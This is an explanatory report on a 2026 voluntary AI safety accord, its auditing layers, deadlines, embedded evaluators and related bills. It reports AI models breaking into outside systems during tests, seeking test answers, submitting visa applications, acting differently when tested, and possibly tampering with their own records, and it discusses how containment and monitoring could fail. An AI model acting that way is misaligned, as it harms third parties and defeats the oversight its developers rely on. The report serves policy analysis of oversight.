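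- An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

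The promise about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents and differs in kind from the rest. A company can keep most of the accord by following a procedure, even if the procedure fails. But a company that promises to "ensure" that its model does not break into other people's systems is promising a result, and the owner of the system may well notice if the company breaks that promise. The promise also applies whatever the reason for the break-in, whether the model mistook its environment for a simulation, as Anthropic's did, or was looking for test answers.

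The accord covers training, so it applies before release, when the damage had occurred. Its use of the word "alignment" also raises the question of whether a model will hack without permission, which the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 does not measure. The accord leaves the companies to answer that question.

The design is familiar from finance, where several groups with different interests check the same work.

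| The 2026 accord | Company accounts | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Rules such as requiring two people to approve a large payment | Limits on how much a trader may risk |
| Internal checking team | Internal auditors | Risk managers, and separately internal auditors |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Accounting firm whose opinion shareholders can read | Accounting firm, plus government examiners |
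| Independent board committee | Audit committee of independent directors | Audit and risk committees |

Banks usually describe their risk controls as three lines of defence. Traders and their managers follow limits, risk managers set and enforce them, and internal auditors check both groups. The accord assigns internal checking to a single team. If that team helps design the controls and then assesses them, it will be judging its own work. Banks separate the two jobs to avoid this.

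Financial auditors also have accounting standards that apply to every listed company, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions about the same figures. No equivalent standards exist for judging whether a model is safe. An evaluator can confirm that a developer's alarm works as designed and still have no basis for deciding whether it goes off early enough. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could fill this gap. Until they do, auditors will largely measure each company against that company's own aims.

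The biggest difference between the accord and corporate financial reporting is that the accord has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act behind its controls. It borrows the arrangement of internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee that Enron already had when it collapsed in 2001. Those controls failed to stop Enron's managers from hiding debts. Congress responded the following year with Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts, allows them to be imprisoned for knowingly certifying false ones, and created a body to inspect auditors.

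### How one fault would pass through the layers

Suppose a developer tests its models on 40 groups of computers. Each group has an alarm that should sound when a model contacts a machine outside the company. An engineer sets up one group in a hurry and forgets to switch on its alarm.

The internal controls should catch this first. A program could compare the list of computers with the list of working alarms every night and block tests wherever they do not match. Without such a program, the internal checking team should find the fault by trying to contact a harmless outside machine from each of the 40 groups and noting which alarm does not go off. The team should then make the engineer repair the alarm, test it again, and search the network records for anything a model did while the alarm was not working.

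The outside auditor will probably have less time. If it tests ten groups chosen at random, it has a 25% chance of picking the faulty one. If the engineer made the same mistake on four groups, the chance that the auditor finds at least one rises to

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%.

An auditor who first asked which groups were new could use fewer tests and still do much better than either figure. The quality of the audit therefore matters at least as much as the promise to conduct one.

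The board committee's job is to follow up on faults, not to test alarms. If the internal team reports a fault in March, the engineers call it fixed in April and the auditor finds it again in June, the committee should notice and ask the chief executive why. A committee that meets every three months would hear of a new fault after about 45 days on average, which is slow for an industry that has at times released several models in a single quarter.

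Several layers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Say the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor each miss one fault in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of faults. But if all three rely on the same records, and one fault in ten leaves no trace in them, the share that they miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%,

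which is 13 times as high. A model that tampered with its own records would produce just this kind of fault. An auditor that collects some evidence for itself would add more protection than another team reading the developer's reports.

Suppose the auditor finds the silent alarm on a Tuesday and the developer plans to release the model that Friday. In Mascellino's account, none of the layers has the power to stop the release. The auditor can report the fault, and the board committee should see that the company repairs it, but the company does not have to delay the release until it does. The chief executive still decides whether to release the model, unless the board intervenes.

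A board can normally give a chief executive orders, and it can delegate that power to a committee. OpenAI did so in September 2024, when it announced an independent board committee with the power to delay a launch. That power did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened during a test and there was no launch to delay. A committee meant to prevent such incidents would also need the power to stop training and testing.

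The committee's members would also have to be secure in their jobs. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who displeases him. An accounting firm that finds serious problems in a company's books can also put pressure on the company through its opinion, which shareholders read. Under the accord as Mascellino describes it, the auditors' reports go to the committee.

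### What "morally binding" adds

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". In practice, no court will enforce it as a regulation and no agency will fine a company for ignoring it. Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and 新京报 reported that the document lists no penalties.

A moral obligation can still influence a company. The leaders signed by name, on camera and in front of each other, and a company that never hires an auditor will have to explain why it didn't when its rivals did. Employees can cite the accord in arguments with their managers. These pressures work best on promises that outsiders can observe, such as hiring an auditor or setting up a committee, and much less well on whether the committee asks hard questions.

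Trump also called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage. The comparison overstates the accord, which doesn't set out who may overrule whom, as a constitution does. In its own commentary, Newsweek objected to regulating such a dangerous technology through morality, a word it does not associate with corporate boardrooms.

In Mascellino's paraphrase of one clause, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories commit to them regardless. The companies therefore can't excuse inaction by pointing out that Congress has not legislated. The clause does not commit the White House to propose anything.

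Reports differed on how likely a law was. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the accord left legislation possible, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. But Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The phrase "may eventually make sense" is weak evidence of a plan to legislate when both the president and the Speaker sound unenthusiastic.

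The executive order that Trump signed the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), has even less to do with safety. It directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law allows, and it places no duties on developers.

The new term, "superintelligence", could lead readers to think the accord concerns only future systems far more capable than people, since researchers usually reserve the word for those. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) clarify in *AISN #83* that the word refers broadly to AI in the accord, so the promises apply to the frontier models that companies are building now.

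### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| | The 2023 commitments | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Scope | For testing and reporting, mainly new public models above a set level of power | Frontier models during training and deployment |
| Duties | Eight promises, including red-teaming, public reports, watermarks and research | Four layers of control, and regular meetings on standards |
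| Checking | Outside experts help to test models, but nobody audits the promises | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Whether or not a law follows |
| Deadlines | No completion dates | First dates set in December 2026 |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering models before their release and by calling for someone outside the company to check whether its controls work. In 2023 a developer could keep its promise on outside testing by letting independent experts attack a model for a week, without showing anyone how it handled the results. Under the accord, an evaluator should examine the whole system of controls, including whether the company fixed the last fault found.

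The public may learn less from the accord than from the 2023 commitments. The 2023 signatories promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, and Wang and colleagues could later score the companies because the companies had put evidence on their websites. A company could build all four layers of the accord without publishing anything about them. An outsider repeating the study for the accord would mostly have to rely on the companies' own claims. The earlier promises remain in effect on their own terms, which helps with the five companies that made them but not with xAI, which didn't make them.

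The accord is also narrower than the 2023 text. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that enter systems they should not. The earlier text also covered discrimination, privacy and ways to recognise AI-generated pictures. The summer's incidents explain the choice, and the six developers are more likely to carry out a short list than a long one, but the accord offers nothing to people worried about biased or deceptive AI.

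The two administrations also described their promises differently. The Biden White House called its voluntary commitments a first step towards binding obligations and made part of them a legal duty within about three months. In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance instead praised his administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

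### The argument over self-policing

Trump defended self-policing on grounds of expertise, telling reporters that models are very complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Developers do know their models best, but the remark fits poorly with the accord he had just signed, which relies on outside auditors examining a company's systems closely enough to judge its controls. If auditors can do that, government examiners could in principle learn to do it too; otherwise, the auditors will be of little use.

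Trump also expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" people who use AI for harm. That may deter criminals, but it does not address the summer's incidents, in which a developer's own test caused the damage and nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally deals with companies that mislead or harm consumers.

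Zuckerberg made a more modest claim, saying that the accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do and that "this is a start". Open Magazine reported that he also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The companies have a selfish reason to comply, since another break-in would damage all of them. But because they share the benefit of public confidence, each is also tempted to leave the heavy spending to the others, as King and Lenox described among chemical companies. xAI received the same presidential endorsement as Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute had given xAI an F in July and Anthropic had the highest grade.

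Huang and Amodei both signed the accord, but it did not settle their disagreement over safety and innovation. Huang said developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between the two. He may be right in the long run, because customers will not buy agents that attack strangers. In the short run there is some conflict, since Amodei would not have needed to call for a slower pace if safety required no trade-offs. After the meeting, Amodei said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. He wanted the country to win the race and to "win safely".

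In the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The best argument for this position is that companies can set up an audit in months and will learn which checks find real faults before any legislature writes those checks into law. AI auditing has almost no established practice for a law to build on, unlike accounting, which had decades of it before Sarbanes-Oxley.

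The accord's critics do not generally object to the four layers. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to support it. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. He argued that those dynamics drive unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public.

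"The only way" is too strong, because a working alarm reduces the risk of a break-in whether or not a statute requires it. Regulation also depends on companies having controls that somebody can inspect. Pascal has the stronger argument on incentives, because the accord neither makes a careless developer pay for more of the damage nor protects a careful one from losing customers while it waits. Courts would have to decide whether existing law already does some of this, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

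On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them, according to Duball's summary of the report. Executives had wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Both sides can use this evidence. An internal team with a direct line to a board committee is designed for this situation, because it gives worried engineers someone to tell other than a manager who is in a hurry. But OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, and the warnings did not prevent the break-in. A new reporting line will help only if the people who receive the warnings are willing to delay the work.

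Some of this became easier to judge in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month and set January dates for standards and board reviews.

### Who held the six safety tasks after the accord

| Safety task | Who held it | What the accord added |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer | A promise by six companies to meet and agree on common standards |
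| Testing | Each developer, with government tests where it agreed to them | An outside auditor to assess the developer's controls |
| Deciding on release | Each developer | Reports to a board committee, with no duty to wait for repairs |
| Monitoring after release | Each developer | Internal controls during deployment, and people to check them |
| Responding to incidents | Each developer, although the government could still use export controls | A board committee to make sure the company repairs faults |
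| Paying for harm | Whoever bore the loss, unless a court, contract or insurer shifted it | Nothing |

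## Outside auditors and the first deadlines, October to December 2026

The accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 set no dates and put no official in charge of carrying it out. President Trump announced a task force five days later, and on 3 December the companies agreed with the task force's leaders to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither the accord nor the December timetable explains how to ensure that an auditor is competent, has the access it needs and is independent enough to give a developer bad news.

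### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

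The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to "determine the federal government's responsibility", according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton also promised to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, and end on 12 February 2027. At that meeting, it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers (Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026)). The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", the last of which is relevant to the summer's break-ins.

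The task force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine a developer, demand documents or delay a release. Its members can still use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives consumers about its safety work. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

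Days before the meeting, the task force had told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

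They did not attach a penalty to the warning, though companies that remembered the June export controls may have taken it seriously. Michael is now building a system through which developers can alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It could collect reports of near misses that state law doesn't cover. California's SB 53 generally requires a report only when an incident causes injury or creates a catastrophic risk, and a stray visa application does neither. But a company would not break federal law by failing to report a near miss.

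The task force's members disagree about how much oversight is wise. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. So Michael, who was given the job of building the reporting system, is one of the members most sceptical of regulation. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write rules that assume "a static set of knowledge". He thought the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

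### The dates agreed on 3 December

Clayton and his three vice chairs met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House published the resulting commitments that evening. It listed SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI business, as the sixth company. Stan set out the dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
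| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the other four, which are firm promises. A company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee does not meet until April could still say that it had aimed for January. The whole accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

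Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. An auditor who starts work on 2 January may have only a roadmap to compare with what the engineers have built. The board committee could then meet on 31 January, the day the standards are due, and review the company's compliance without any outside findings. A first meeting can still be useful if the directors agree what the auditor will examine and when it will report.

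The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, publishing it, fixing any faults it finds or agreeing on standards that apply to all six companies. The January standards are "internal", so each company writes its own. A developer could meet every deadline by 31 January and not receive its first audit report until 2028.

The December statement may also have changed the auditor's job. In the accord, as Mascellino summarised it, the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work. In the statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing what a model does rather than checking whether the company would notice if the model did something dangerous. An auditor could test a model's hacking ability for months without learning that a network alarm was switched off.

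### Who is qualified, and who pays

The accord does not define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) called this a "critical gap" in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune. The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. She argued that two developers could both hire an external auditor by 31 December and meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. One might pay a firm to spend a week confirming that its written policies exist, while the other might let a team attack its test network for three months.

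An AI auditor needs two kinds of skill, and Desai argues that neither is enough for every part of the job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work. Assurance professionals, such as accountants and security auditors, know how to examine a company's controls and judge evidence. An accountant would ask for a complete list of test computers before choosing a sample, but might not realise that a model can behave better when it recognises a test. A machine learning researcher might know that about models but not think to ask for the complete list.

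Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm would probably gain from such rules. Rules that favoured established assurance companies could also exclude small research groups that know more about frontier models. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and her commercial interest is a better reason to choose carefully who writes the qualifications than to go without them.

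In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen predicted that the six companies would write the standards themselves. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expected Clayton to let them form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. Clayton knows the model because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body. Nguyen warned that nobody would trust the six companies if they alone decided what safety means and who judges it. He proposed adding banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members, and using a national laboratory to bring in the security agencies' priorities.

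These additions would help, but FINRA also has legal powers that a voluntary AI body would lack. A developer could leave such a body and keep training models. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that it expels can lose its business. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules.

The accord lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. An auditor in that position risks losing both the audit and the other work if it reports a problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore bars an auditor from also keeping a listed client's books, designing its financial systems or acting as its internal auditor. The Act also requires an audit committee of independent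 board members to hire and pay the auditor, and the partner in charge to hand over after five years.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

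The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the change in payment alone contributed. Model safety also lacks the legal limit and agreed unit of measurement that pollution has. But the six companies could copy the arrangement without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### What an auditor must see and may tell

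An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model can learn a lot about the model but almost nothing about the company's controls. To check those controls, an auditor needs the records of training runs and tests, the rules that trigger alarms, a list of past incidents and the freedom to question engineers without their managers present. It should also be able to run surprise tests. Developers have fair reasons to be nervous, because each extra person with this access could leak trade secrets or let in a spy. The auditor therefore needs strong security of its own.

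Publishing audit reports raises a similar conflict, because a report that a particular alarm does not work would help an attacker until the company repairs it. Financial auditors publish an opinion with the annual accounts and discuss sensitive details with the audit committee. An AI auditor could likewise publish its scope and overall conclusion but withhold the details of a fault until it is fixed. Desai asks for reports that state their limits and material findings, because a customer may otherwise mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

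The auditor's independence matters most when it finds a serious problem. Under the accord, the finding goes to a committee of the board, and the developer then decides whether to run more tests, repair the fault or restrict the release. If the developer disputes the finding, it can try to narrow the audit or look for a more agreeable auditor next year.

A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. An auditor that discovers illegal conduct must tell the company, and if the directors fail to deal with a serious case, it must be reported to the SEC. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by Sarbanes-Oxley, inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Nobody has a similar duty to inspect the auditors hired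 under the accord.

According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards already carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. Suppose an auditor tells the directors of a listed developer in March that its alarms do not work, and the company assures investors in April that its models are under control. If a break-in in May sends the share price down, shareholders can sue over the April statement, with the auditor's report as their best evidence.

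The argument is sound but limited. The threat of a shareholders' suit gives directors a personal reason to read what the auditor sends them. But securities law protects investors, so the owner of the computers that the model broke into gets nothing from the suit, and a very profitable company's share price may hardly move after a break-in that ruins a small victim. The threat can also make audits worse, since a company's lawyers may prefer a narrow audit that puts as little as possible in writing.

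### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Two of the signatories had brought in outsiders before the December deadlines were set. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

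This is a large improvement on earlier testing, in which outsiders often got brief access to a model just before its release. People who work inside a company for months can see how it makes decisions, notice when an experiment goes wrong and ask why a deadline moved. They can also look at models the company uses internally and may never release.

Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners work for public agencies, a bank has to let them in, and their agencies can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and they have no power to stop anything. METR does have more freedom in one respect, since a bank examiner's findings about an individual bank normally stay confidential. A draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

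METR can therefore put pressure on Anthropic mainly by publishing, so the limits on what it can publish matter. A narrow power to redact can protect a trade secret or an unfixed weakness, but it becomes a problem if the company also uses it to remove an embarrassing conclusion. METR could guard against this by marking every redaction and stating whether the missing passage affects its findings.

Access can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may want to be invited back, since it has few other chances to study an unreleased frontier model. A fixed-term contract that the developer cannot end early would reduce this dependence.

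### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, Transluce builds tools for studying models' behaviour, and Goodfire studies the computations inside models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

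Four specialist assessors may notice problems that one would miss, but some problems may fall outside all of their assignments. If one examines deception, another dangerous abilities and the other two the model's behaviour and internal workings, none of them may be responsible for checking the network around a test, which is where OpenAI's precautions failed in the Hugging Face break-in. That weakness could remain even if each assessor did excellent work.

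Delaying a report can also make it less useful. If a developer releases a new model every three months and an assessor agrees to hold its findings for two months, customers will read them when the model is about to become obsolete. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an assessor with other sources of income and good access to other developers can more easily refuse.

The lack of rules on conflicts of interest matters in Goodfire's case. Anthropic, one of the signatories, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. The investment need not affect Goodfire's work, and OpenAI presumably knew about it when it chose the firm. Accounting rules forbid many such ties between an auditor and a client, and they might also be relevant to ties with the client's rival. The accord does not require assessors to disclose such ties.

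| | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The board's audit committee | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it examines | Accounts, under common standards | Anthropic's work, with access like an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| What the public sees | An opinion on the accounts | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | The assessors' reports, after redactions and any agreed delay |
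| Who inspects the assessor | A public oversight board | Nobody | Nobody |

Because METR is present at both companies, it can compare their precautions and notice if one company's are much weaker. Its presence at both also shows how few organisations can do this work. If all six signatories wanted six embedded evaluators each, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models and do not work for a developer. The companies have four weeks to find auditors, and those that start late may have to choose between an overstretched research group and a large assurance firm with little experience of frontier models.

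### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI has also published an example of the accord's first layer, a company's internal controls. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Greg Brockman, its president, signed the accord during the pause. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company had changed.

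Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

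The reviews address a weakness in the accord, which never requires a company to stop and decide whether a model is safe to use internally. Cutting the internet connection is probably the most valuable change, because it works even if nobody notices that a model is misbehaving. However, it also means researchers can no longer let a model fetch live information during training.

The 35 seconds cover only the time after somebody gives the order. If a monitor takes ten minutes to notice a break-in and an engineer needs two more to decide, the model has 12 minutes and 35 seconds to act. Faster detection would then save far more time than a faster switch. An auditor could measure both by staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty.

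The other controls are harder to check. A model that searches for holes in its own containment may miss some, or fail to report one, so an outside team should search as well. A safety case can look convincing because its writers left out a possibility that would weaken it. An auditor would need to challenge its assumptions, and the board would need to know which ones the auditor rejected.

### Whether these arrangements would satisfy the accord

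The accord accepts an outside "auditor or evaluator", so a research group such as METR can qualify if it assesses the company's controls and its findings reach the independent board committee.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to satisfying the accord. METR's staff have enough access to examine the controls, and Anthropic cannot suppress their conclusions. To satisfy the accord in full, Anthropic would have to make examining the controls part of METR's job and send the findings to a board committee. Access is not enough if the six spend their time measuring what models can do.

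Whether OpenAI has met the auditing commitment depends on what it agreed its four assessors would examine. It could reasonably claim to have met it if at least one can test the containment system, the halt order and the reviews. If all four study only the models, OpenAI still lacks an auditor in the accord's sense. The December wording is easier to satisfy, because any of the four could be said to monitor model safety.

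Both companies could therefore use agreements they had already made to report compliance on 31 December. The better test for all six will be whether they name their auditors and publish the scope of the work. If a developer releases its models' weights, that scope should also explain what the auditor can check once other people run their own copies.

The 120 days given to Clayton's task force end less than two weeks after the January deadlines. It may have to advise Trump on whether self-policing is enough before any of the new auditors has delivered a report.

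## How promises could become legal duties: Congress, courts and regulators in 2026

A company that misses the accord's December deadlines does not break any federal law. Congress could change that with a statute. Even without one, a court could hold a developer liable for misleading customers or investors about its safety work, or for taking less care than a reasonable company would. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of its frontier safety bills, and the most important lawsuits were only weeks or months old.

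### Three bills and who would hold the power

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first proposed in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

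*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would do the work.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
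| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who pays for harm | Existing law decides | Existing law decides, as far as Hashim and colleagues describe the bill | The developer, if its model takes unintended actions against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

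The July version of FRONTIER shows most fully how the accord's promises could become duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. The government would license these organisations, whereas nobody licenses the auditors that companies are hiring under the accord.

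Under the bill, a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A developer that ignored its own framework for 90 days could face up to $90 million in penalties, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation. The bill would also require a report whenever someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 has no such rule, so it did not cover the summer's break-ins.

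The July bill is weaker on how safe a model must be. The verifier would check whether, given the company's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, that would permit a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster as long as the expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. Most of the risk would fall on people with no connection to the company, which would collect much of the benefit.

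Under the July text, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, but they could still restrict one on other grounds. The threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, which a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not reach.

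Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this combination of private verifiers and limited emergency powers unusually promising. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, suggests that government-run testing could instead be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with model releases. FRONTIER's verifiers would be paid by the companies they assess, which could tempt them to be lenient, but the government could revoke their licences, which gives them a reason to be strict.

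The SAFE AI draft goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. The summer's damage occurred during internal use. CAISI, the department's testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI development.

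The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Developers released six models in one recent three-month period, and at that rate they would release about 36 more during those 18 months.

### The retreat from preemption

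In June, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, blocked states only from adding their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but this narrower preemption was still aimed at SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, praised the speed of the work but criticised the loss of state laws and whistleblower protections.

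By December all three bills left stronger state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The change on state laws may make a bill harder to pass, since the administration wants federal law to override them. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

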